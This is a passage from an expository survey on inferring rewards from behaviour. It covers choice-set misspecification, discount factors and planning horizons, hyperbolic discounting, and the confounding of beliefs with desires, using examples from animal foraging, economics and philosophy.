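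In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied what happens when a robot infers a person's reward from their choice but is wrong about which options they considered. In their opening example, a shopper buys an expensive, brightly packaged bag of peanuts without noticing a cheaper and bigger bag beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that the shopper likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

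They classified the errors by whether the robot's list left out options, included extra ones or did both, and by whether the person could really have chosen the best option on either list. They then simulated people choosing routes across 20-by-20 grids containing lava and a goal. The robot inferred how much the person minded lava and long journeys, and planned its own route accordingly. Regret is the true reward the robot lost by using the wrong list instead of the right one, so negative regret means the error helped. Each average covers 24 cases.

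| Could the person choose the best option? | The robot's list | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too short | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too long | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some options missing, others added | −0.001 |
| No | Too long | 0.23 |
| No | Some options missing, others added | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the wrong list often made no difference to the robot's route. Freedman and colleagues also proved that the errors in the first two rows cancel out on average. If the best option is on both lists, the person picks it whichever list is the real one, so swapping the lists turns any loss into an equal gain. The proof holds only if each pair of lists is as likely as the same pair swapped, which an analyst who tends to forget options can't assume. And because the errors cancel only on average, they may still do real harm in a single study.

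The large average in the last row came from a few cases with very high regret, the worst being 24.7. In one example, the person could choose between only two routes, both poor, and took the one with slightly less lava. Every other route on the robot's list was shorter or had less lava, so to the robot the person seemed to have picked the worst one available. It concluded that the person liked both lava and long journeys, when in fact the person disliked both.

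Even one wrong option in the robot's list can matter. In another grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot's list also included a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The robot assumed that the person had considered and rejected this route, and its regret was 0.67.

An analyst discovers the error immediately if the person does something that isn't on the list. This happens less often with a longer list, but Freedman and colleagues still suggest making the list too long rather than too short, because that makes the mild errors in the table's second row more likely and the severe ones in its last row less likely. This seems sensible for avoiding the worst cases, but a list that is too long can still cause errors, as the peanut robot's did.

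### Cells and steps

Animals move continuously, while most models need a finite number of states and actions. Analysts therefore divide space into cells and time into steps. A fine grid quickly becomes impractical, because dividing each of d variables into N parts gives Nᵈ states. The guppy model divided each of two angles into 36 parts, which gave 1,296 states. Adding the distance to the shelter at the same resolution would have given 46,656 states, but the films contained only 7,816 different transitions between states.

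Coarse cells also have a drawback. Schafer and colleagues acknowledge that their ten-degree divisions imply that a fish finds every angle within a division equally good. They suggest choosing the width based on evidence about how accurately the animal can navigate. At the fork, if one cell covered both a shelter and the open ground beside it, we could not infer a liking for the shelter.

How the observer divides up the actions can change the inferred reward, even when the animal's behaviour stays the same. Suppose the observer treats the left and right sides of the far path as two separate actions, and the animal uses each on a quarter of its visits. The softmax rule now compares 50 per cent for the near path with 25 per cent for each far one, so the near path must be more valuable. With σ at 0.1, the far food's inferred worth falls from 1.23 to 1.14.

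The length of a time step matters because the discount factor applies to each step. If the observer halves the step, the near trip takes two steps and the far trip six. Keeping γ at 0.9 then gives a ratio of 1/γ⁴, or 1.52, the same as if the observer had discovered a five-step path. Changing γ to about 0.95, the square root of 0.9, restores the original ratio. Shorter steps also multiply the number of decisions. At ten frames a second, a fish that swims straight for one second counts in the guppy model as having chosen its direction ten times.

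### What researchers can measure

Unlike most other assumptions, the dynamics are often something researchers can measure independently of the agent. Gaspar, Temple-Boyer and colleagues (2025), in *Swim, baby, swim*, did this for young loggerhead turtles in the North Pacific. A satellite tag records how a turtle moves over the ground, which is the sum of its swimming and its drift. The researchers estimated the drift from models of currents, wind and waves, and subtracted it.

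To see how far they could trust the result, the researchers applied the same calculation to drifting buoys. A buoy doesn't swim, so any movement left over after the subtraction must be error. They could then attribute to swimming any patterns that appeared in the turtles' corrected tracks but not in the buoys'. The smallest turtles swam north and south with the seasons while the currents carried them east. Many of the larger ones swam west against the current, towards Japan, where they had hatched. Biologists had once supposed that young turtles mostly drift. Researchers had already used the tracks in more than 20 papers, but a better model of the dynamics revealed behaviour that those papers had not described in detail.

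The buoys provide a measured baseline for movement without a goal, which the worm and guppy studies lacked. The baseline is imperfect because wind and waves push a buoy and a turtle somewhat differently. A stand-in for a worm's inertia would be harder to find, because the worm's own muscles produce the movement.

In a laboratory, researchers can also choose the dynamics. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that first observes an expert under each available set of dynamics, then repeatedly chooses the set that should reveal the most about the reward. It needed substantially fewer demonstrations than a method that did not choose the dynamics. So far it works only for small environments with a finite number of states and for rewards that are weighted sums of features.

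An analyst can only partly measure which options an agent had. A camera can show whether a path was flooded, and a shop's records can show that the cheaper peanuts were on the shelf, but not whether the shopper noticed them. The analyst chooses the cell sizes and time steps, and can at least repeat the calculation with different ones. The agent's discounting and beliefs are harder to check, because the evidence for them comes mainly from the choices the analyst is trying to explain.

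## Discounting and planning horizon

An animal may ignore a distant reward because the delay makes it worth very little, or because the animal doesn't look far enough ahead to consider it. A discount factor γ reduces a reward's value smoothly as the delay grows, while a planning horizon excludes any reward that lies beyond it.

The difference matters at the fork where the near patch is one step away, the far patch is three steps away, and the animal splits its visits evenly. The table shows what the observer would infer about the food under different assumptions.

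| Assumption | Worth of the near food | Worth of the far food |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99, no limit on the horizon | 1 | 1.02 |
| γ = 0.9, no limit on the horizon | 1 | 1.23 |
| γ = 0.5, no limit on the horizon | 1 | 4 |
| γ = 0.9, horizon of three steps | 1 | 1.23 |
| γ = 0.9, horizon of two steps | 0 | Anything |

The first three rows follow from the ratio 1/γ². With a two-step horizon, the animal doesn't take the far food into account, so Q(far) is 0 while Q(near) is γ · r_near. An even split means that these are equal, so the near food must be worth nothing. The far food could be worth any amount without changing the animal's behavior. Few biologists would believe that a hungry animal gets nothing from eating, so they would probably reject the two-step horizon. Extending the horizon from three steps to three hundred would not change the inferred rewards.

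No discount factor has exactly the same effect as a planning horizon. Kim and colleagues prove that γᵏ is positive for every number of steps k, so discounting never reduces a reward to zero. An experimenter could therefore tell the two apart by adding food to the far patch. An animal with γ = 0.1 would split its visits evenly when the far food was worth 100 times the near food and favour the far patch above that ratio, whereas an animal with a two-step horizon would not respond to any amount of added food.

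### Why choices do not reveal the discount factor

Every discount factor in the table fits the even split perfectly. Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002) proved that this holds in general, and Abbring and Daljord (2018) restate the result in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. If an analyst knows the dynamics and every choice probability, and has set the reward of an anchor action to zero in every state, then exactly one reward function fits the data for each discount factor γ from 0 up to (but not including) 1.

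The proof uses the anchor to calculate the value of each state and then the reward of each action, and it can do this for any discount factor γ. An analyst who picks too low a γ will attribute too little of an action's appeal to its consequences and too much to its immediate reward.

Abbring and Daljord note that researchers therefore usually fix γ at a plausible value, such as 0.95. They object that this choice often has no economic justification, and that estimates of people's discount factors vary widely between groups and situations. The choice matters more as delays get longer. If the far food were 100 steps further away than the near food, an even split would imply that the far food was worth 2.7 times as much at γ = 0.99 and 7.5 times as much at γ = 0.98.

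### Changing the future but not the present

To learn γ from choices, an analyst needs something that changes the agent's future rewards but not its immediate reward. The assumption that the immediate reward doesn't change is called an exclusion restriction. Abbring and Daljord give an example from American drug insurance. Patients paid 25 per cent of the cost of their prescriptions until their total spending for the year reached $2,510, then the full cost until it reached $5,726. A patient who ignores the future will cut back only after passing $2,510, while one who looks ahead may cut back sooner. If a given drug is worth the same to a patient at two levels of spending below $2,510, any difference in how often the patient buys it at those levels reflects concern for the future.

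At the fork, the experimenter could move both patches one step further away. The original difference in value is

Q(near) − Q(far) = γ · r_near − γ³ · r_far

and the new one is

γ² · r_near − γ⁴ · r_far = γ · (γ · r_near − γ³ · r_far)

which is γ times the original. Under the softmax rule, the logarithm of the ratio between near and far visits therefore also shrinks by a factor of γ. If the animal took the near path on 80 per cent of visits before the move, it will do so on 78 per cent afterwards if γ is 0.9, and on 67 per cent if γ is 0.5. The observer doesn't need to know what either food is worth or how noisy the animal's choices are, as long as these stay the same.

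This experiment has two weaknesses. If the animal split its visits evenly before the move, it will still do so afterward whatever γ is, so the experimenter would first have to change the amount of food at one patch. The predictions for γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.95 differ by only about one percentage point, so the observer would need thousands of visits to tell them apart.

Abbring and Daljord prove that an exclusion restriction narrows the discount factor γ down to a set of separate values, which may contain more than one. In an example with three states, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 fit the same data equally well. An agent that gives little weight to a large difference in future rewards can behave just like one that gives a lot of weight to a small difference.

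The same thing can happen at the original fork. Suppose the observer assumes that both patches hold the same food, worth ten times the noise σ. If the animal takes the near path on 85 per cent of visits, γ could be either 0.9 or about 0.18. At 0.9, the animal values both meals highly and mildly prefers the sooner one. At 0.18, the far meal is worth almost nothing at the fork and the near meal is worth only a little, so the difference between them is the same.

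A single exclusion restriction is enough to identify the discount factor when the agent has an action that resets the situation. In Rust's study of bus engines, replacing an engine sets its mileage back to zero, so what happens afterwards doesn't depend on how worn the old engine was. Identifying the discount factor of Harold Zurcher, the superintendent, would then require assuming that a bus costs the same to run at two different mileages, which Abbring and Daljord admit is questionable.

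Using two restrictions can also help narrow down γ. In another of Abbring and Daljord's examples, one restriction allows γ to be 0.17 or 0.90 and the other allows 0.07 or 0.90, so only 0.90 satisfies both. They then imitated sampling error by altering the choice probabilities by amounts too small to show at two decimal places. The solutions became 0.16 and 0.91 for one restriction, and 0.25 and 0.68 for the other. Allowing for error, the data were consistent with any γ from 0.10 to 0.28 or from 0.79 to 0.91, so an analyst could not tell whether the agent was very impatient or fairly patient.

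Unlike the unrestricted model, a model with an exclusion restriction can conflict with the data. For example, if there are only two states and two actions, and the rewards are the same in both states, the agent should choose the same way in both. If it doesn't, something in the model is wrong. However, a false restriction may still fit the data perfectly and give the wrong discount factor, and therefore the wrong reward.

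### Agents who differ only in patience

Another way to learn γ is to observe several agents who want the same thing but differ in how much they care about the future. Cao and colleagues showed that two such agents can be enough to identify the reward if the analyst already knows both discount factors. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) study the case where the analyst doesn't know them. One of their examples is a group of doctors who all want patients to breathe without a ventilator but differ in how quickly they try to wean them off it.

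Yao and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on the state. Each additional agent then adds one equation for each state-action pair, but only one unknown value for each state and one unknown discount factor. With enough agents, there are more equations than unknowns, and most wrong guesses about the discount factors lead to a contradiction.

They tested this on three simulated tasks, such as choosing between a small reward nearby and a large one far away. For each task, they tried every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01. With three agents, only the true combination was consistent with any reward. With two agents in the simplest task, every combination was consistent with some reward, and about 40 per cent of those rewards performed poorly on new tasks.

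These calculations used the agents' exact policies. When Yao and colleagues ran one of their learning algorithms on the simplest task, it estimated discount factors of about 0, 0.35 and 1. The estimates put the agents in the right order but did not match the true values.

Extra agents would not help at the fork. Each new animal would add one percentage to explain and one unknown discount factor, so the unknowns would always outnumber the percentages. The method also depends on the agents sharing a reward, which is easier to arrange in a simulation than in nature. For example, a hungry animal may be less patient than a well-fed one, but it probably also finds food more rewarding.

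### Foraging monkeys

*Learning the Discount Factor in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, 2023), a master's thesis at the University of Toronto, estimated rewards and a discount factor γ together for wild vervet monkeys. The data came from a field experiment in which monkeys collected food from a set of platforms, either alone or with a competitor. Zheng assumed that a monkey's reward depended on the type of food it got and the distance it traveled. The method searches for the weights on these two features and the value of γ that together make the recorded routes most probable.

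Zheng found that the monkeys were farsighted and valued only their preferred food when they foraged alone. When they competed, they valued immediate rewards in much the same way, but how much they valued the future depended on their social rank. If Zheng had fixed a single γ for all the monkeys, the model would have either attributed differences between dominant and subordinate animals to their liking for food or dislike of travel, or fitted them badly.

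Zheng could estimate γ because the reward had only two weights, which applied at every platform. Abbring and Daljord warn that restricting the form of the reward in this way, often arbitrarily, makes it unclear how much of the estimate comes from the data and how much from the restriction. If monkeys also care about something Zheng left out, such as staying away from a dominant rival, the estimate of γ could absorb some of its effect.

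Competition makes patience especially hard to measure. Suppose a monkey has a γ of 0.99, but there is a 10 per cent chance at each step that a rival will take the food first. A distant meal then loses about 11 per cent of its value with each step, just as it would for a monkey with no rivals and a γ of 0.89. Zheng included the rival's likely actions in the transition dynamics. One version took them from the recorded frequencies, and another calculated them by assuming that each monkey reasons about what the other will do. The estimates of patience depend on the accuracy of these models. Mistaken beliefs can also make a monkey look impatient, for example if it overestimates how long a trip takes.

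Zheng also found that the measure of fit was not guaranteed to have a single peak as γ varied, so a search could stop at a value of γ that was better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

### Impatience that changes with time

The discounting described so far reduces a reward's value by the same proportion with each step of delay. Much behavioural research suggests that *hyperbolic discounting* describes people and other animals better. Under it, a reward t steps away keeps 1/(1 + kt) of its value, for some positive k, so the proportion lost at each step falls as the delay grows.

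An observer can't tell hyperbolic from ordinary discounting by watching an animal at the fork. With k at about 0.13, an even split implies that the far food is worth 1.23 times the near food, just as it does with γ = 0.9. The two predictions differ if the experimenter moves both patches ten steps further away. An animal with a constant γ will still split its visits evenly, but the hyperbolic animal will now favour the far path, because two extra steps matter less when both patches are distant. It will take that path 61 per cent of the time if σ is 0.1, with the near food's worth as the unit.

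People's preferences can reverse in the same way. In a classic example by the economist Richard Thaler, people who prefer one apple today to two tomorrow tend to prefer two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. Such a person may make a plan and later abandon it, so an analyst also has to decide whether the person expects to abandon it.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the problem with the example of joining a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, each one step after the last. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it looks better than going home, which is worth 0. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

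Skalse and Abate define three kinds of agent. A *resolute* agent sticks to its original plan, so it joins and exercises. A *naïve* agent doesn't expect to change its mind, so it joins but then goes home. A *sophisticated* agent foresees that it won't exercise, so it never joins.

All three agents have the same reward function and discounting, but an observer who assumed a constant γ could infer very different rewards from their behaviour. The naïve agent pays for a membership and never uses it. An agent with constant γ that plans well would do this only if it didn't mind paying the fee. The sophisticated agent seems not to care much about getting fit.

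Skalse and Abate prove that the reward remains ambiguous even when the discount function is known. For naïve and sophisticated agents who choose by softmax, behaviour identifies the reward only up to a version of potential shaping, which moves reward from one step to another without changing behaviour. They also prove a limit on using an inferred reward to predict what someone would do with different discounting. If the two discount functions give different weights to a reward one step away, then in nearly all environments where every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, any true reward has an alternative that produces the same behaviour under the agent's own discounting but different behaviour under the new one.

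The fork with berries on the left and nuts on the right shows why. At γ = 0.9, an animal that prefers nuts and one that enjoys the right-hand path both go right 71 per cent of the time. At γ = 0.5, the animal that prefers nuts would go right only 62 per cent of the time, because the nuts come a step later. The one that enjoys the path would still go right 71 per cent of the time, because its reward is immediate.

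This is a problem for anyone who hopes to infer what people really want and then help them act on it more patiently. The analyst has to know which rewards are immediate and which come later, and the person's behaviour doesn't show this. However, the theorem allows reward to attach to any state, action or outcome. An observer with good reason to think the animal is indifferent between the paths can rule out the alternative at this fork.

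Economists often use a simpler model of impatience, in which a future reward t steps away keeps β · δᵗ of its worth. δ is an ordinary discount factor, and β, which is between 0 and 1, further reduces the worth of every reward that isn't immediate. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) prove in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that choices alone identify neither β nor δ, because for any pair of values, some reward function fits the data.

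Two exclusion restrictions usually narrow β and δ to a few possible pairs if people foresee their own bias. But Abbring and colleagues found that, in realistic samples, only the product βδ can be estimated precisely. This product determines how people weigh the present against the future as a whole, and a higher β with a lower δ has nearly the same effect on their choices. Abbring and colleagues suggest looking directly for preference reversals, or for people who choose to restrict their own future options to avoid temptation.

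### How far ahead people look

Most methods of inferring rewards assume that people plan over an unlimited horizon. But Kim and colleagues cite experiments in which time pressure made people plan less far ahead, and the prospect of a large loss made them stop considering what might come after it. An earlier study by Felso and Lieder (2022) used a single planning depth for each person, whereas Kim and colleagues let the depth change from moment to moment.

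In one of the two datasets, 52 people guided a simulated pedestrian across roads within 30 seconds. In the other, 47 people drove a simulated car along a three-lane road and tried to overtake the other cars. The pedestrian model allowed planning depths of 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps, and the driving model allowed 12 to 24 steps, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds.

The method has two stages. In the first, a program learns a reward function for each person by trying to distinguish the person's real behaviour from simulated behaviour. The simulated behaviour comes from several planners that share this reward but plan to different depths. In the second stage, another program learns how much weight to give each planner in each situation. Kim and colleagues compared the result with a standard model with no horizon limit. This was the same method that Fu and colleagues used to train a disabled robot to crawl.

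The table shows how often each model's most likely action matched what the person did, on maps and traffic scenarios not used in training.

| Model | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no limit on the horizon | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One fixed depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Depth can differ between episodes | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| Depth can differ between moments | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Direct imitation, with no reward | 0.689 | 0.794 |

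Letting the planning depth vary from moment to moment gave the best predictions of any model that included a reward. For pedestrians, a single fixed depth achieved more than half of the improvement over the standard model, while for drivers most of the improvement came from letting the depth vary. Direct imitation predicted actions even better in both tasks. A simple rule based on the time left before a collision matched 79.4 per cent of the drivers' actions, so accurate prediction doesn't require a correct account of what people want.

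The more important result for inferring rewards is that changing the assumption about planning altered the inferred rewards only slightly more than retraining the same model did. Kim and colleagues correlated the rewards that the standard model and their own model inferred for each person. The correlation averaged about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. When they trained the same model twice from different random starting points, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.85 for pedestrians and 0.83 to 0.88 for drivers.

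This is evidence against the view that assumptions about planning always decide the inferred reward. At the fork, changing the horizon from three steps to two made the near food worthless, but no change that large occurred here. However, the two models differed less than their descriptions suggest. Each of Kim and colleagues' planners explicitly adds up rewards for a limited number of steps, then uses a learned estimate for the value of everything after that. If this estimate were perfect, the planning depth would make no difference.

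Suppose the animal at the fork looks only two steps ahead but remembers that the far path usually ends in a good meal. If its memory is accurate, it will value the far path at γ³ · r_far, as if it had looked three steps ahead, and the observer will again infer a ratio of 1.23. A short horizon distorts the inferred reward only if the agent misjudges or ignores what lies beyond it. Kim and colleagues' result therefore provides little evidence about people who ignore the distant future.

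The agreement between the models was also far from complete, since a correlation of 0.75 means that one reward accounts for only about 56 per cent of the variation in the other. Kim and colleagues point out that their model differed from the standard one in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon. They don't claim to have found people's true rewards, and two models can agree because they share a mistake.

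Kim and colleagues checked whether the inferred depths meant anything by comparing them with people's answers to questionnaires. Depth varied less in more anxious pedestrians (a correlation of −0.30), but this was no longer statistically significant after they allowed for how well people did at the task. They also measured how much a person's depth changed near another vehicle. More impulsive drivers increased their depth more (a correlation of 0.42 after the same adjustment), while more impulsive pedestrians tended to reduce theirs, though not significantly. The drivers' measure was unreliable, since it varied considerably when the researchers retrained the model. A stronger test would be to put people under time pressure and see whether the inferred depth falls, as Kim and colleagues suggest.

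### When a wrong discount factor predicts better

*On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) shows that the value of γ that best predicts behaviour not used to fit the model can differ systematically from the agent's own. An analyst might still choose γ this way because the agent's own value is so hard to identify.

They simulated experts with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 in four kinds of task. Two were grids with a few rewarding squares, and in the other two the reward depended on nearby objects. They inferred a reward from a limited number of the expert's actions, using various values of γ, and then planned with the same γ. They counted the states in which the resulting policy chose a different action from the expert. In all four tasks, and with every amount of data they tried, the policy closest to the expert's came from a γ below 0.99.

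The reason is overfitting. When γ is high, more policies can be optimal for some reward, so it is easier to find a reward that fits the few recorded actions by accident. Xu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total reward lost by following the inferred policy is at most

2R / (1 − γ)² · √(log(|S| · N / 2ε) / 2n) + R · (γ₀ − γ) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ))

where γ₀ is the expert's discount factor, R is the largest possible reward, |S| is the number of states, n is the number of recorded actions, N is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, and ε is the chance that the bound fails. As γ rises towards γ₀, the first term grows because of overfitting, while the second shrinks because the analyst is planning with a more accurate discount factor. The best compromise may lie somewhere below γ₀.

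The bound explains the pattern but is too loose to determine which γ to use. With γ₀ at 0.99 and γ at 0.9, the second term alone is 90R, close to the 100R that is the most any policy can lose. Xu and colleagues chose γ by fitting the model to 80 per cent of the data and testing it on the rest. This gave policies closer to the expert's than using the true discount factor did.

This method is sensible for imitating an expert, but it would mislead a biologist who wanted to measure an animal's patience, because it would have made all the simulated experts seem less patient than they were. With plenty of data, one of the two algorithms Xu and colleagues tested did well even when γ was close to zero. It could match the expert's action in each state without looking ahead, but a reward inferred this way does little more than restate the policy.

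The same caution applies to planning horizons. Kim and colleagues describe a study of routes in Google Maps in which a model with a ten-step horizon predicted drivers' routes at least as well as one with no limit. That is a good reason to use the ten-step model, which needs less computation, but it doesn't show that drivers plan only ten steps ahead.

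## What the agent knows and believes

An analyst can measure an environment perfectly and still infer the wrong reward, because an agent acts on what it believes about the environment. Take the fork again, where an animal splits its visits evenly between a near patch, one step away, and a far patch, three steps away. Suppose both patches always hold food, but the animal thinks the far one holds food only with probability q. The far path is then worth, in the animal's view,

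Q(far) = γ³ · q · r_far

An even split makes this equal to γ · r_near, and so

r_far / r_near = 1/(q · γ²)

With γ = 0.9 and q = 1, the ratio is 1.23, as before. If the animal thinks the far patch holds food half the time (q = 0.5), the ratio is 2.47. We can infer only the product q · r_far from the choices, because an animal that expects food there half the time behaves exactly like one that values the food half as much but is sure of finding it.

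The usual way to set q is to assume *rational expectations*, meaning that the agent's beliefs about the dynamics match the true probabilities, so q is 1 here. The assumption is fairly safe at this fork, since an animal that takes the far path on half its visits and always finds food there should learn to expect it.

Assuming rational expectations is much less safe for paths that the agent avoids. Suppose the near food is worth 1, the far food is worth 1.23, and the noise σ is 0.1, but the animal thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance of finding the far food. It will take the far path about once in 3,300 visits, so it will hardly ever discover its mistake. An observer who assumed rational expectations would conclude that the far food was worth only 0.12.

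The observer could test for a mistaken belief by letting the animal see the full patch just before it chooses. An animal that had doubted the food was there, and valued it at 2.47, should now take the far path almost every time. An animal that already knew about the food should keep splitting its visits evenly. But this test also assumes that seeing the food changes what the animal believes and not how much it wants to eat.

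### Betting on an egg

Philosophers also face this problem when they explain ordinary actions. Mongin (2011), in *La théorie de la décision et la psychologie du sens commun*, gives the example of a lecturer who shows no slides. The lecturer may believe that philosophers disapprove of slides, or may want to dazzle the audience with an incomprehensible text. Donald Davidson held that we always explain an action by a belief and a desire together, and that different pairs explain the same actions equally well. He thought that the mathematical theory of decision could reduce this ambiguity but never remove it.

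Frank Ramsey, who helped found that theory in the 1920s, was more hopeful. He wanted to measure beliefs by offering people bets, because "all our lives we are in a sense betting". The statistician Leonard Savage later developed the idea into a full set of axioms, and illustrated the theory with a cook who has broken five eggs into a bowl and isn't sure whether the sixth is fresh.

To find out what the cook thinks, we can offer a choice between a dollar if the egg is rotten and a dollar if it is fresh. The prize is the same, so the cook should pick whichever outcome seems more likely. To get a number, we can look for the certain sum x that the cook would accept in place of a dollar if the egg is rotten. If p is the cook's probability that it is rotten and u is the utility of money, then

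u(x) = p · u(1) + (1 − p) · u(0)

which gives

p = (u(x) − u(0)) / (u(1) − u(0))

For sums this small, utility is roughly proportional to money, so p is about x. A cook who would accept 30 cents thinks there is about a 30 per cent chance that the egg is rotten.

The method works only if a dollar is worth the same to the cook whether the egg is rotten or fresh. Economists call a person's utility *state-dependent* when the worth of an outcome depends on the circumstances in which the person gets it. In Mongin's example, the prize is an omelette, and a rotten egg would disgust the cook so much that the cook would no longer care about eating. Given a choice between a bet that wins an omelette if the egg is rotten and one that wins an omelette if it is fresh, the cook will choose the second, even when almost certain that the egg is rotten. Money can cause the same problem when the stakes are high,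 since people facing a risk of death value a prize differently depending on whether they live or die.

State-dependent utility lets an analyst trade belief against desire without limit. Expected utility is a sum over the possible states s,

Σ p(s) · u(s, a(s))

where a(s) is the outcome of act a in state s. We can multiply the probability of each state by any positive number and divide the utilities in that state by the same number, and every term stays the same. (If the new probabilities do not sum to 1, rescaling them all doesn't affect any choice.) For example, one cook thinks the egg is 80 per cent likely to be fresh and values a dollar equally either way. Another thinks the chances are even but values a dollar four times as much when the egg is fresh. They will make all the same bets.

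Savage ruled this out with an axiom. In inverse reinforcement learning, restricting the reward features can also rule it out, which helps identify the agent's beliefs as well as its rewards.

Later theorists dropped Savage's axiom and asked people for more information, such as whether the cook prefers an omelette when the egg is fresh to no omelette when it is rotten. Nobody can choose between these, because the egg is either fresh or rotten, so the cook has to state a preference. With enough such answers, theorists can recover the cook's probabilities completely. Davidson would reply that each new kind of evidence needs a new assumption, in this case that the cook's answers are truthful and consistent with the cook's choices. Mongin accepts this but thinks the new assumption is worth making because it replaces a less plausible one.

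Mongin also points out that a theory of choice can make testable predictions before anyone has measured the probabilities. Kenneth Arrow proved, with some auxiliary assumptions, that an insurer should offer contracts that cover all of a loss above a deductible. The result holds whatever the probability of a loss. This is a good answer to Davidson's pessimism for people, but the pessimism is harder to dismiss for animals, because they cannot state preferences between things they could never choose between.

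If an analyst restricts neither beliefs nor goals, no behaviour can count against the claim that a system is acting rationally on some combination of the two. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that every system has at least one such interpretation, and they note that there are usually several. One trivial interpretation, in which the system believes its success doesn't depend on what it does, always works. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that any reward fits any behaviour relied on letting the agent plan in any way. McGregor and colleagues instead assume ideal planning, so the freedom to fit any behaviour comes entirely from the choice of beliefs and goals.

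They also find that beliefs and goals remain entangled as the system learns. In their framework, the system tries to succeed at least once but may not know when it has. An observer can always interpret its beliefs as following Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, provided the system also assumes at each step that it has not succeeded yet.

### Expectations in economics

Economists face the same problem whenever people choose without knowing what will happen. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates it with the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters have taken as evidence that people care about fairness.

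Manski works out what six types of proposer would offer. Three are selfish and want as much money as they can get. The other three are fair, meaning they want to maximise the product of the two players' payoffs. Within each group, the proposers differ only in how likely they think the responder is to accept. The table shows their best offers out of $100.

| Chance that the responder accepts, in the proposer's view | Selfish proposer's offer | Fair proposer's offer |
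|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% to 100% as the offer goes from nothing to half | $25 | $50 |
| Rises from 0% to 100% as the offer goes from nothing to half | $50 | $50 |
| Rises from 0% to 100% as the offer goes from nothing to everything | $50 | $67 |

Four of the six types offer exactly half, and two of those four are selfish, so an even split doesn't show that a proposer is fair. Removing the responder's right to refuse would distinguish the selfish proposers from the fair ones. Beliefs about refusal would no longer matter, so the selfish proposers would offer nothing, while the fair ones would still offer half.

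Beliefs matter just as much in studies of why people go to college. Manski compares three such studies. One assumed that students expect to earn the average income of earlier students in the same field. Another assumed that young people know how income depends on their ability. The third assumed that they judge a college by their own test score and the average score there. None of the researchers had asked young people what they expected.

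Manski showed with a simple model that a researcher who assumes students know their own prospects may wrongly conclude that young people don't care about the financial returns to education. Suppose college adds $20,000 a year to the income of able students and nothing to anyone else's, but students don't know which group they are in and all expect the average gain. The two groups will then enrol at the same rate, even if everyone cares a great deal about money. The researcher may take the equal rates as evidence that the extra $20,000 doesn't matter to students.

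Rawat and Rust call rational expectations a "strong identifying assumption". It is attractive because an analyst with enough data can estimate the true dynamics and use them as the agent's beliefs. Manski finds the assumption implausible in most cases, because a young person trying to predict the returns to college faces the same problem as labour economists, who still disagree about it. The theory of rational choice does not support the assumption either, since Savage's axioms require people's probabilities to be consistent but not correct.

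Manski proposes asking people for their probabilities. Since the early 1990s, economists have surveyed people about their chances of losing a job or becoming a victim of crime, and about their future income and returns on the stock market. An analyst can use the answers in a model in place of assumed beliefs, or to check those assumptions. Manski (2017), in *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*, reported that economists had gradually become less reluctant to collect such data. Koşar and O'Dea (2022), in *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models*, reviewed work that uses these data in models of individual choice.

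People surveyed about their beliefs may not have precise probabilities in mind, so Manski suggests letting them answer with a range. To predict choices in new circumstances, an analyst also needs to know what people would believe then, and their present beliefs may be a poor guide.

Some economists object to such evidence on principle. In 2008 Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that only choices should count as evidence for or against an economic theory, and that two theories implying the same choices are the same theory. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, reply that other sciences regularly find new kinds of evidence, and that their theories are often about more than the evidence. Archaeologists, for instance, study old pots to learn how people lived.

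In an example from Dietrich and List, Franz leaves the office to buy a cappuccino at Starbucks. He may want coffee and believe that there is none in the office, or he may know that there is some and simply like going to Starbucks. His past trips fit both explanations, but if someone tells him about the coffee in the office, he will stay at his desk only if the first is right. An employer deciding whether to put up a sign about the coffee would want to know which explanation is right, and could easily find out by asking Franz.

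### Impatience or ignorance

Researchers cannot ask animals what they expect, and guessing wrong may have made many animals look more impatient than they are. In a common test, an animal repeatedly chooses between a small reward soon and a large reward later. The experimenter often adds a pause after the reward, called a buffer, and makes it longer after the small reward so that every trial takes the same time. An animal that wants as much food as possible should then always take the large reward. Many animals often take the small one, and researchers have usually attributed this to impatience.

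*Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* describes an experiment by Blanchard, Pearson and Hayden (2013) on whether monkeys understand the buffer. In the standard version, each trial lasted 6 seconds and the buffer averaged 3 seconds. In a second version, the buffer was 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 seconds and didn't depend on which reward the monkey chose. The researchers then fitted a model in which a monkey tries to get the most reward per second in the long run but may misjudge the length of the buffer. In both versions, the buffer length that best explained the monkeys' choices was shorter than the real one.

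An example shows how much this changes the verdict. Suppose a monkey can have one drop of juice after 1 second or two drops after 4 seconds, in a trial that always lasts 6 seconds. If it thinks that a buffer of w seconds follows either reward, it will compare

1/(1 + w) with 2/(4 + w)

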